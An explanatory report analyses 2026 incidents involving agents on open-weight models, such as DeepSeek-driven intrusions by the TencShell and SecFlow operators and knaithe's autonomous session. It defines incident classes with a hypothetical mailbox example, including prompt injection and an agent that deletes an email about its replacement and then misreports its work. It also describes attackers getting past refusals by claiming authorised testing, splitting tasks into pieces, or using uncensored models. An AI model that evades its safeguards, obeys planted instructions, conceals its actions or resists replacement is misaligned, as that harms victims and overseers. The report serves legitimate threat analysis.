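# Incidents involving autonomous agents built on open-weight models, through 2026

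## What is an open-weight agent, and what counts as an incident?

An open-weight agent is a program that acts on a computer under the direction of a language model that anyone can download. The model chooses each action, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending a message, running a command or deleting a file. An agent can cause harm in several ways. A criminal can use it against a victim, or an outsider can take control of it. It can also make a mistake during a harmless task, or do something harmful that no person wanted, which is the possibility that worries safety researchers most. These cases can all have the same result, such as a deleted file, so distinguishing them requires separate terms.

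### The model and the agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer adjusts during training. The weights encode everything the model can do, as well as its tendency to refuse certain requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls a model open-weight when the public can download its weights. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are families of such models. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps control of the weights and lets customers use the model only through services it runs or licenses.

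Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can switch off any filter supplied with the model, retrain the model itself, and pass on copies without limit. The developer cannot take back what it has released. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which is closed, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model library Hugging Face.

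A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called the agent framework, runs it in a loop. The loop lets the model plan and act toward a goal over many rounds, which fits the definition of an agent that *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses. The framework gives the model a text containing the goal, the available tools and what has happened so far. The model responds with a plan and a tool call, such as a request to list the unread mail. The framework makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or somebody stops it.

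That text is the model's context. It is the only information the model has about the job, and its length is limited. When a job runs long, the framework may summarize the older part to make room (compaction), and the summary can omit an instruction that the owner gave at the start.

The framework and the model are separate products, so a headline about an "open-source agent" may well concern a closed model. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source framework that works with whichever model the user picks. In a two-week laboratory study, Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on it, four using Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two using Claude Opus 4.6, a closed one.

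OpenClaw also wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default to look for things that need attention. The timer starts the turn, but the aim usually still comes from something a person wrote earlier, so an agent that acts with nobody at the keyboard may only appear to have started a task on its own. In the laboratory study, humans initiated most of the actions, and the agents hardly ever used the timer to advance a project by themselves, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously.

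### Who can log, refuse or cut off

A person can use an open-weight model through its developer, through another company that hosts it, or by running it at home.

An open-weight model used through its developer's own service works much like a closed model. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has terms for programmers that let it restrict, suspend or close an account without notice, keep records of suspected illegal activity and report it to the authorities. Its privacy policy, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, lets it collect prompts, uploaded files and chat history. The company can therefore log activity, refuse requests and cut off users, but these documents don't show whether it does so in a given case.

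Because the weights are public, other companies can sell access to the same model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) points out that these hosts also tie each request to an account, so they can warn a customer, slow down their requests, or suspend or close their account. But hosts see only what the agent sends to the model and what the model returns, not what the agent's tools then do. They also differ in what they store. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, lists some that don't routinely store anything after processing, some that may keep prompts only to prevent abuse, and others that keep prompts for a stated period. A host can also refuse requests, but the customer can then use the same model through another host.

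A model that runs locally has no provider overseeing its use. Ollama is a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, and according to Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company has no access to prompts that users process there. There are no logs unless the user keeps them, the only refusals are those the developer trained into the weights, and there is no account to close. If the user rents the machine, the cloud company can still shut it down, but only if someone identifies the machine. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan that found 175,108 machines running Ollama that were reachable from the public internet. Just over 48 percent of them advertised tool calling, which an agent needs. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting, so the scan could not count private installations. Ollama also sells access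 to cloud-hosted models, and it does process those prompts, so knowing that an agent "ran on Ollama" is not enough to tell whether its model ran locally.

Anyone who has an open-weight model's weights can also alter it so that it no longer refuses requests, producing what is called an abliterated model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, both abliterated models and models retrained for the same purpose. Other users had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, often under separate accounts, so deleting the original does not remove the copies.

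Using an uncensored model is poor evidence of crime by itself. Of 1,643 applications built on uncensored models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group was general chatbots. Uncensored models run on commercial services as well as private machines. Venice.ai, a commercial host, commissioned one and sells access to it. Most of that model's refusals are gone, but Venice.ai could still close a user's account.

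### When openness is part of the cause

Openness contributes causally to an incident only if a closed provider could have stopped the act. We can test this by imagining the same agent with the same instructions on a closed model and asking whether the provider could have refused, noticed and closed the account, or withdrawn a faulty version. If an agent given a harmless task deletes the wrong folder in one step, the answer is usually no, because any provider would have served the request. The answer is probably yes if a hacker spends weeks breaking into networks with a local model that has been abliterated (modified to remove its refusals).

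Whether open weights contributed to an incident can depend on how the model was run. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used DeepSeek's model for cyberattacks with a framework named Hermes Agent. According to the entry, the hacker chose the model because Western providers' safety controls blocked such attacks. But if the hacker reached the model through a hosted service, the attacks depended on the host's tolerance rather than on open weights, and a closed model from an equally tolerant provider would have worked as well.

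The test also tends to overstate what openness contributes, because "could have stopped" is weaker than "would have stopped". Chocron and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group ran against roughly thirty targets with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, even though its model is closed.

Openness can also contribute to harm in a less obvious way, through tampered copies of a model. Open-weight models often pass between many people before they reach a user, and Casper and colleagues note that any of them can build in a harmful behaviour, such as a hidden trigger. A closed developer who keeps the weights shuts strangers out of this process, so harm from a tampered copy counts as harm in which openness played a part.

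### Incidents and near misses

From here on, an incident is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but failed, happened in a test, or was contained.

The two best-known public collections use other definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts both actual and near harm as incidents and accepts allegations. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably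 have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For near harm, someone or something outside the system should have prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The guide also excludes laboratory tests and proofs of concept by default.

If an agent in a test tries to break out of its sealed environment and fails, the OECD's definition of a hazard could cover the attempt, but the AI Incident Database would normally leave it out. This report includes such attempts as near misses because a laboratory can keep the full log, and without a log it is hard to tell what input the model had received when it acted.

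Dividing events more finely than the databases do can also help. The OECD labels the DeepSeek case an incident because the hacker's manual attacks succeeded, although the same hacker's autonomous attacks failed at login barriers. On those facts, the agent's part was a near miss and the rest was ordinary manual hacking.

### Five classes

Several research groups have sorted harmful agent behaviour already. Chocron and colleagues divide it by the operator's intent, which leaves an agent's own blunder and a stranger's planted instruction in the same box. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) pulls those two apart. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, separate misuse, malfunction and misalignment by asking whether the situation was benign and whether the system was working properly. What these divisions lack is a place for the decisions an agent makes in the middle of somebody else's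 crime. Hence five classes:

- Human-directed misuse: a person set the harmful aim, however much of the work the agent did.
- Delegated choice: a decision the agent made for itself in pursuit of the aim a person had set. As a class it sits inside misuse and does not replace it.
- Malfunction: the agent had a harmless task and erred, or lost an instruction.
- Hijacking: an outsider took the agent over, for example through instructions hidden in something it read (prompt injection).
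- Self-directed misbehaviour: the agent did something harmful or forbidden toward an end that nobody had given it.

The first question in classifying a case is who set the goal. The next is whether anyone had forbidden the act and, if so, whether the prohibition was still in the model's context when the agent acted. The harder questions, which come last, are whether the act served a goal nobody had assigned, and whether the agent hid the act or kept going after an order to stop.

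In a hypothetical case, Nadia tells an agent running on her laptop to tidy her mailbox, archive the newsletters, and delete nothing without asking her. The agent archives the newsletters, and nothing has gone wrong.

In another version of this case, the mailbox is so large that the framework has to condense the context, and the summary omits Nadia's ban on deleting. The agent then deletes 600 old messages, including her only copy of a lease. This counts as a malfunction. Nadia had forbidden deletion, but the ban was no longer in the model's context, and the agent deleted the messages as part of the tidying she had asked for.

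Suppose the ban is back in place, and someone plants a message in the inbox telling any agent that reads it to forward the bank letters to a stranger. The agent forwards them. This is hijacking because the agent forwarded the letters to serve the stranger's aim, even though it was doing what Nadia wanted a minute earlier.

Suppose there is no planted message, and a thief uses Nadia's password to tell the agent to forward the bank letters. This is human-directed misuse. The agent still does all the work and the result is the same, but the person operating it set the harmful aim.

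Suppose the thief gives a vaguer order, to get money out of this mailbox. The agent reads the correspondence, notices that Nadia's firm owes a supplier, and writes to the accounts department in her name with new bank details for the supplier. The thief delegated the choice of supplier and trick to the agent, but the case as a whole is still misuse.

In another version of the Nadia example, the agent can see the ban and her mailbox contains no planted message, but one email mentions that she will replace the agent on Friday. The agent deletes that email and reports that it has only archived newsletters. This looks like self-directed misbehaviour, because nobody had asked the agent to keep itself running and the false report conceals the deletion. However, the agent could have misfiled one message and then summarised its work badly, which agents also do. That explanation would be less plausible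 if the agent also looked for other copies of the email, or carried on after an order to stop that had demonstrably reached the model.

The last class is hard to establish because the act alone seldom shows which class an incident belongs to. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to fix a full disk and wipes a production database. In the terms above, this is a malfunction if the agent was still trying to free space, since it took a wildly excessive step toward an authorised goal. If it had abandoned the repair and adopted destruction as its goal, the same command is hijacking or self-directed misbehaviour, depending on where the new goal came from.

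The fifth class is narrower than "misalignment" as some researchers use the word. Chen and colleagues describe a hospital agent that, under time pressure, sends patient records to an outside service to summarise them faster. They count this as misalignment because the situation was benign and the system worked. Here it counts as a malfunction, because the agent was still doing its assigned job. Breaking a plainly visible rule to finish a task is also a malfunction, though the term is an awkward fit for something that looks so much like a choice. If the agent covers its tracks or defies a stop order it has read, the incident belongs in the fifth class, because neither was part of its assignment.

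### Which model was it?

A case can have a clear class and an unknown model. Model attribution, the evidence for which model drove the agent, takes one of four values:

- Open-weight and confirmed: logs, configuration files or a statement from someone with direct knowledge name an open-weight model.
- Mixed: the evidence shows open-weight and closed models at work in the same operation.
- Unknown: the evidence names only a framework, or only "AI".
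- Closed: the evidence names a closed model.

The model behind an incident can easily end up recorded as "unknown." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), about an OpenClaw agent acting out of control in a real mailbox, lists OpenClaw as the system involved but no model. Filling the gap with whatever model most people were running at the time would be the kind of inference about developers that Atherton and McGregor forbid their editors to make. Victims can rarely help identify the model because they see only the agent's actions. When an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company detected and contained the attack, but Chocron and colleagues recount that nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source. That emerged only when Hugging Face's investigation and OpenAI's own came together.

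Even when a model's name is confirmed, it may be unclear where the model ran. "DeepSeek" in an attacker's logs may refer to a model running on DeepSeek's own service, another host's servers or the attacker's own computer. Only in the last case was the model outside any provider's control.

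## What have states and criminals used open-weight models for?

In the known cases from 2025, programs sent a language model a prepared question and used whatever it returned. By mid-2026 attackers had put models inside agents, which read the result of one step and chose the next, and some attackers ran several agents on the same job. Few of these attackers relied on an open-weight model alone. Most used DeepSeek or Qwen alongside Claude, Anthropic's closed model, so the open-weight model's contribution has to be assessed case by case.

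### LameHug and PromptLock

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* also classes LameHug as Russia-aligned, and as among the first malware in active use to call a language model. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug sent an open-weight Qwen model hosted by Hugging Face a prewritten request for commands that would gather details about the machine and copy documents. It then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

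The security site SnailSploit discusses LameHug under the heading "Code That Thinks at Runtime", which makes it sound more like an agent than it was. The results never went back to the model, so it could not detect that a command had failed or choose another one. A programmer could have written much the same commands into the malware. The model was mainly useful because its wording can differ from one run to the next, which makes the malware harder to detect for antivirus software that looks for fixed text. Open weights contributed little, because Hugging Face ran the model and could cut off access, and a closed model that would list ordinary system commands would have worked just as well.

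PromptLock was a prototype built by researchers at New York University, who uploaded it to a malware-scanning service while testing it. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning malware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. The researchers then recognised the program as their own. No criminal had used it, and it had no victims.

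The prototype used gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, to write scripts that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them. The model did more than the one in LameHug, because it had to write working code for whatever machine the prototype ran on. But the surrounding program supplied the prompts and fixed the stages of the attack in advance, so the model did not choose what to do next.

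Unlike LameHug, PromptLock shows an advantage of open weights. Malware that depends on a closed model has to carry an account key that the provider can cancel. An attacker can run gpt-oss-20b on their own machine without such a key.

### The FortiGate campaign

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with modest skills used language models to help break into FortiGate firewalls, which sit at the edge of an organisation's network and often let staff connect from outside. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) counts more than 600 compromised devices in more than 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. The attacker probably wanted money, and Amazon knows of no link to a state.

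The attacker got into firewalls by finding login pages exposed to the internet and trying common passwords, so they did not need a flaw in the firewalls themselves. They copied the settings of every device they got into. Those settings contained staff passwords and a description of the internal network, which the attacker used to get further into the network. In several organisations they took the complete database of user credentials. They also targeted backup servers, a common step before a ransomware attack.

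Amazon found that the attacker used at least two commercial model providers but did not name them (The Hacker News, 2026). The names DeepSeek and Claude come from the blog Cyber and Ramen's separate analysis of an exposed server holding more than 1,400 files. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the server appears to belong to the same campaign. A program on it called ARXON sent information about each victim's network to the two models, which returned attack plans and lists of weaknesses. According to Cyber Security News (2026), which relies on the same analysis, DeepSeek wrote the plans and Claude assessed the vulnerabilities.

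Amazon describes a different division of work, in which one service built most of the tools and did most of the planning, and the attacker turned to the other for help when stuck inside a particular network. This description is hard to match to the Cyber and Ramen account, so we don't know which of the two models was the main one.

The exposed server also revealed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. CyberInsider describes these as targets that the attacker's software processed, which doesn't mean it broke into all of them. However, each run started from a FortiGate configuration file. If the attacker had stolen all of those files, the number of compromised firewalls would be well above the minimum Amazon gives.

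Most of what AWS describes is a person asking for advice, rather than an agent acting on its own. In one case the attacker submitted the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more machines. A person who carries out such a plan and reports back does the job of an agent framework. But the exposed server also held a Claude settings file that approved several hacking tools in advance, so they could run without anyone confirming each command. The part of the operation most like an agent was therefore set up around Claude.

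Nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepSeek did anything Claude had refused to do. Amazon calls both services commercial, which suggests that a provider was running DeepSeek's model. No one has shown that a second closed model would have served this attacker less well.

### TencShell: DeepSeek inside Claude Code

In June 2026 Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, found a case in which the models did much more of the work themselves. It was following servers linked to malware called TencShell when it found a folder of 2,431 files that the attackers had left open to the internet. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes the contents, including stolen source code, copies of login pages and logs from the attackers' AI tools. The notes in the folder were in Simplified Chinese.

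According to Hunt.io, the operation split the work between Claude Code and DeepSeek-v4-pro. Claude Code ran commands, kept sessions going and handled several tasks in parallel. DeepSeek-v4-pro worked out the attack logic, wrote scripts and made decisions. When a break-in failed, the models revised the code for another attempt. LameHug could not do this because its model received no information about the results. An instruction file also directed Claude Code to build fake login pages, test them and keep improving them.

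Hunt.io calls this a two-model split, but there may have been only one model. Claude Code is an agent framework that users can connect to models other than Claude, and Hunt.io describes DeepSeek as the "underlying reasoning model". If DeepSeek was the model running inside Claude Code, then an open-weight model made all the decisions, and the prompts went to whoever hosted DeepSeek, not to Anthropic. If Claude was also running, the case is mixed. Hunt.io's description fits either reading, so "mixed" is the safer label for now.

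The headline of the investigation mentions four countries, but the attackers only broke into systems in three of them:

- In Taiwan they compromised two companies, a chemical manufacturer and a maker of telecoms equipment. They probed eight more without breaking in, including shipping companies and drone makers.
- In Thailand they got into a government administrative system and took the names, national ID numbers and positions of government employees.
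- In Afghanistan they took source code and database credentials from a government application that collects citizens' complaints, which gave them access to the complaints.

The fourth country is the United States, where Hunt.io found preparation but no confirmed intrusion. The attackers' scans had listed two NASA machines, but nothing further happened to either. The folder also contained unfinished copies of the D.C. Council and Delaware County, Pennsylvania, websites. The copied D.C. Council login page was complete, but Hunt.io found no code in the pages that would have captured a password. That code could have been on a server Hunt.io didn't see, or the attackers may not have written it yet. The attackers also extracted administrator account data from a large payment company, so the damage extended beyond the three countries' governments and manufacturers.

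The security company Deepwatch argues that the split let the attackers get around the safety restrictions of Western models by giving DeepSeek the reasoning that Claude might have refused to do. This is plausible, and would be a clear benefit of using DeepSeek. But Hunt.io does not report that Claude refused anything, and plenty of attackers have gotten Claude to do similar work. Hunt.io also doesn't show that the attackers ran DeepSeek on their own machines, so any benefit may have come from a permissive provider rather than from open weights.

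### SecFlow: workers with interchangeable models

Hunt.io's second investigation, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (September 2026), covers a different campaign with different servers and targets. It centres on SecFlow, the operator's own software for managing a team of agents. SecFlow split a short objective into tasks and gave each task to a specialised worker, such as one for reconnaissance or one for writing reports. The workers shared files, so a later worker could build on what an earlier one had found.

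The operator could change the model behind a worker without changing how it received its tasks. The configuration contained five options:

| Model | Agent software | Where requests went |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude agent wrapper | The operator's private relay |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen Code | The operator's private relay |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Claude agent wrapper | The operator's private relay |
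| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen Code | DeepSeek's own service |
| Qwen | Qwen Code | Alibaba's cloud service |

In the third row, DeepSeek's model runs inside software made for Claude, which may have been the setup in the TencShell case. In all five options the operator had loosened or switched off the requirement that a person approve the agent's actions.

None of the five options has been shown to be a local model. Two connected directly to the companies that made the models. The other three went through relays that the operator controlled, and a relay can forward requests to almost any model. Hunt.io found that a related address was running Sub2API, a program that pools several paid accounts behind one connection and can be used to hide account sharing or get around regional bans. The Claude relay presumably led to a service with access to Anthropic's model, since Claude's weights are not public.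 The DeepSeek relays could have led to DeepSeek, another host or the operator's own copy. The Qwen model may not have been open-weight, because Alibaba also sells Qwen models whose weights it keeps private, and the configuration that Hunt.io reproduces doesn't identify the version.

An attacker who can switch between models depends less on any one provider. If Anthropic closes an account, the attacker can continue on DeepSeek, and if DeepSeek closes an account, another host can supply the same model. Only the second switch depends on open weights. Hunt.io does not describe the operator switching because of a refusal or a ban, so the operator may never have used this option. Other attackers had similar setups. Unit 42 found that the hacker known as knaithe ran DeepSeek in Hermes Agent as the main tool, with several other models configured alongside it.

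The worst confirmed damage was to the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The operator got in through the staff's office application for files and administration, which accepted uploads that could run as programs on the server. They then ran commands, collected Windows credentials and reached internal databases. They took 822 account records and several health documents, including a report containing patient information. They also created an account with elevated privileges, which could have let them back in after a clean-up.

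No published log connects a particular model to a particular step in the Fengtai break-in. Hunt.io attributes most of the steps to "the operator" and a few to "the agent". The Fengtai evidence also came from a different server than the SecFlow configuration, though the two servers clearly belonged to the same campaign. Hunt.io stresses that the exploitation still depended on conventional scripts, leaked credentials and custom malware, while the AI organised the work.

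The agents are somewhat more closely linked to the damage at a Chinese education platform, because the stolen material was on the same server as SecFlow. The platform ran AI assistants for students, and its management system required no login. The operator obtained 104 complete conversations and the configurations of 23 assistants, then used the passwords in those configurations to collect more. Hunt.io also confirmed that the operator had full access to the database of a university's campus-card system. For other targets, such as the party archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang, the files show only attempted break-ins.

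A mistake also spread through SecFlow's shared files. The files recorded, without evidence, that an attack on Apache Shiro, a component that handles logins, had succeeded. Later workers inherited this claim. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but SecFlow kept assigning workers to install remote-control tools on the system as though they already had a way in. The operator's instructions required workers to reproduce a finding and back it with evidence before accepting it, but SecFlow did not apply this rule.

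The mistake was a malfunction in a case of human-directed misuse, and it hurt the attacker. It doesn't look like deception by a model, because a false statement in a shared file is enough to explain everything that followed, and Hunt.io describes no sign that a worker knew the statement was false. The same weakness would exist if every worker ran on Claude, since the problem was how the team passed information along.

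### Chinese-speaking and state-directed

Hunt.io does not attribute either of its two cases to the Chinese state. For TencShell, it concludes that the language, servers and targets are consistent with attackers based in China, but it declines to name a group. Deepwatch calls the same campaign suspected state-sponsored activity. For SecFlow, Hunt.io says only that the operator spoke Chinese. The break-in at a Beijing district government is some evidence against the Chinese state directing the work, although it does not rule it out.

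TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, says that groups affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. It obtained scripts and logs that showed hackers using DeepSeek at several stages of their operations. Bloomberg reported the findings on August 25 in *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), and NDTV also carried the full text as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

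TeamT5's named examples are more modest than the doubling might suggest. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits vulnerabilities. Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. Huapi used a Chinese model, which the researchers thought was probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. All three could have done this with a model that only answered questions and wrote scripts. The examples therefore support the claim that state-affiliated hackers use open-weight models, but they are weak evidence that these hackers run autonomous agents built on them.

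Attacks doubled while AI use was spreading, but the figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from DeepSeek. The groups could have hired more people or received new orders, and TeamT5 could have become better at finding attacks. The firm also said that it could not always identify the model, and the story gives neither the number of attacks nor the dates that TeamT5 compared. TrendAI's *How APTs Are Weaponizing Trust in the Age of AI* (2026) supports the general trend. It reports that state-aligned groups used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026, and that China-aligned groups used it to improve exploits and build malware.

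TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers preferred DeepSeek because it combined reasonable ability with "very low cyber guardrails". The researchers also mentioned its low running costs and that hackers can customise it. Of these, only customisation clearly depends on having the weights. TeamT5 had seen no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and believed it cost hackers too much to run.

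Private companies also act as intermediaries between the state and hackers. According to an account NDTV carried, the security firm CyCraft found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese startup of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups. One customer's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. The startup used ChatGPT, a closed service, to help build a tool for decrypting a victim's Signal messages. An investigator with only the startup's files could correctly identify its staff as Chinese-speaking hackers without knowing whether a particular job was for the state.

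AI may make attacks harder to attribute. Investigators often link attacks to a group by the distinctive malware they share. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a Bitdefender report on a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its malware collection, which included seven families of remote-control tools. Uren expects grouping attacks by behaviour to become much harder if other groups do the same.

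### Refusals and the choice of model

Some of the best evidence from 2026 shows attackers staying with closed models rather than moving to open-weight ones, because the closed models' refusals were easy to get around. The security company CrowdStrike examined four previously unreported groups that were active between May and August. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED story about the research, reports that the models were mostly versions of Claude, along with some from DeepSeek. All four groups found ways to run their campaigns autonomously for relatively long periods. They often got past the safeguards by claiming the work was authorised security testing.

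State-linked hackers do this too. Google has seen groups linked to China and North Korea pose as security experts to get help from its closed model Gemini. Slime22, a group in TeamT5's research, pretended to be an engineer running tests to use Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company.

Talos, the threat research arm of the networking company Cisco, studied a large collection of logs that attackers' AI tools had left behind. Talos does not report how many cases involved each model. In most cases, attackers got a model to comply simply by claiming to have permission. They also split attacks into harmless-looking pieces. A toolkit called Hephaestus used more than a dozen agents with different roles, none of which was given the whole objective, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. The logs probably understate the use of open-weight models, because Talos concentrated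 on traces from applications such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini, and an attacker who runs a local model in other software may leave none of those traces.

In one case in the collection, an attacker did switch models because the first one refused. A Spanish-speaking operator built an agent on OpenClaw, called it "Alex" and gave it the persona of a criminal hacker. The agent targeted small applications inside the messaging service Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused to look for vulnerabilities, and the operator spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. After guiding the agent through some attempts, the operator let it work through a list of targets by itself.

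In at least one case, the agent went well beyond finding a weakness: it copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. According to its log, it also renamed a victim's Telegram bot to a defacement message. The operator had set the criminal aim, so this is human-directed misuse. The agent may have chosen the defacement itself, but Talos does not say whether the operator asked for it.

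This is the clearest example here of a model without refusals making an attack easier, but its link to open weights is indirect. Talos does not name the uncensored model or say where it ran. It was probably an altered open-weight model, though a commercial host may have been running it. The operator might also have got past the first model's refusal with a better cover story, as many others in the same collection did, but switching models saved them the trouble of finding one.

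## How well did attacks driven by open-weight agents work?

Talos's logs show that a model without refusals can make an attack easier, but they contain little evidence of how well such attacks work. Two investigations from the second half of 2026 provide better evidence, because in both an open-weight model drove the attack and the attacker's own files recorded what the model did. In the first, an agent running DeepSeek worked through a whole attack almost unsupervised but failed to break into any system. In the second, agents running on local models took data from several organisations in Taiwan and Thailand, mostly ones with poor defences.

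### knaithe's agent on May 7

The hacker known as knaithe, who ran DeepSeek in Hermes Agent, works from Zhuhai in southern China. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, could read the hacker's logs and settings because the agent had accidentally put them online. Unit 42 published its findings in July 2026, and its researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that they believe the hacker had no link to any state.

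Hermes Agent gave DeepSeek a command line and let the hacker send it orders through Telegram. It also supplied "skills", written procedures the model can follow when needed. The hacker had written a skill for searching FOFA, a search engine for machines and programs connected to the internet. Another skill, included with Hermes Agent, is meant to get a model to drop its refusals. Unit 42 lists it as available but doesn't report that the hacker used it on DeepSeek.

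Unit 42 reconstructed one session, from May 7, in detail. It could find only one instruction from the hacker, the initial task. Judging by the log, the agent decided everything after that.

The agent first targeted Langflow, a program for building AI applications that had a critical flaw and published code for exploiting it. The agent downloaded the code, found 84 Langflow systems through FOFA and scanned them. One was running a vulnerable version, but the attack also requires the owner to have switched on automatic login or made a workflow public, and this owner had done neither. The agent estimated that the number of exploitable systems was "probably 0" and decided to look for a flaw that affected more machines.

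To find one, it counted how many systems from each of ten product families were online. It then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for attack code aimed at flaws from 2026 and sorted the results by stars, which users give to projects they like. It chose attack code for n8n, a program that automates office workflows. The code had 258 stars, and the flaw it targeted had the maximum severity score of 10. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.

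The n8n attack combines two flaws, so the agent compared version numbers to find which releases had both. It took a sample of about 100 Chinese systems and tried to check the version on roughly 40 of them, but most didn't respond. Three ran vulnerable versions, and one of them had web forms of the kind the attack uses, but the forms all required a login. The agent reread the attack code, determined that the attack needed a form anyone could open, and scanned the rest of the sample, more than 50 systems, for one. It found none, and the recovered log ends there.

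| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Find and attack vulnerable systems | The hacker |
| Start with Langflow | The agent, according to Unit 42 |
| Give up on Langflow | The agent |
| Compare ten product families and choose n8n | The agent |
| Look only at systems in China | Unclear |
| Sample about 100 systems out of 25,209 | The agent |
| Search the rest of the sample for an open form | The agent |

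A human directed the misuse and delegated these decisions to the agent. The log contains no sign that the agent had an aim of its own.

Two of the entries are less certain than the others. The idea of attacking Langflow could have come from 1DayNews, a news service the hacker also ran, which collected reports of new flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. It is also odd for a hacker based in China to attack Chinese systems. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told Cybersecurity Dive, "We do not know if that targeting was intentional". The agent may simply have worked through whatever list it had.

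The agent in this session was more flexible than LameHug or PromptLock, whose programmers had fixed the stages in advance. It recognised a dead end, gave a correct reason for it and found another approach. It also never recorded a failed attack as a success, a mistake the agents in SecFlow and BOSSAI made.

The agent chose its targets poorly, though. It failed on Langflow because it collected targets before checking what the attack required, and it made the same mistake with n8n. It chose n8n largely because many people had starred the attack code, which it took as a sign that attackers were using the code widely. Stars reflect interest in the code rather than how many systems it works on. The severity score wasn't much help either, since Langflow's flaw scored 9.8 out of 10, the same as the two flaws that the hacker exploited successfully by hand.

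### What the hacker did by hand

Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the whole campaign. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* explains that the total includes both autonomous and manual attempts, and that Unit 42 confirmed three successes. The May 7 session accounts for fewer than 200 targets, even if every system the agent looked up counts as one, and the agent didn't break into any of them. Because the article says just below its headline that the hacker tried to exploit more than 400 targets, and explains the total further down, a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that the agent attacked all of them and broke into three.

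All of the confirmed damage came from manual attacks. The hacker used a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages remote access to company networks, to take data from three organisations. They also ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a programming notebook, though IT Brew doesn't mention this. They manually attacked nine web servers and three VPN systems as well, but Unit 42 lists no confirmed break-ins to any of them. The hacker was most persistent with a Malaysian government body, returning over several days and hiding behind a proxy on later attempts.

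The true number of victims could be higher, because the hacker also attacked a batch of machines listed in a file that they deleted before Unit 42 saw it. The number of manual attempts is therefore unknown, so nobody can compare the hacker's success rate with the agent's.

"Manual" here means that the hacker used ordinary scripts and searches rather than having the DeepSeek agent run the attack. A closed model may still have helped with the successful attacks. The hacker had set up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the closed model GPT-5.4 and given it full access to the folders where they developed attack code. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable", but it can't verify that the hacker used Codex to develop them because no Codex conversations survived.

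OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After further attempts, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes belonged to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared its findings. This doesn't show that Codex refused all of the campaign's requests.

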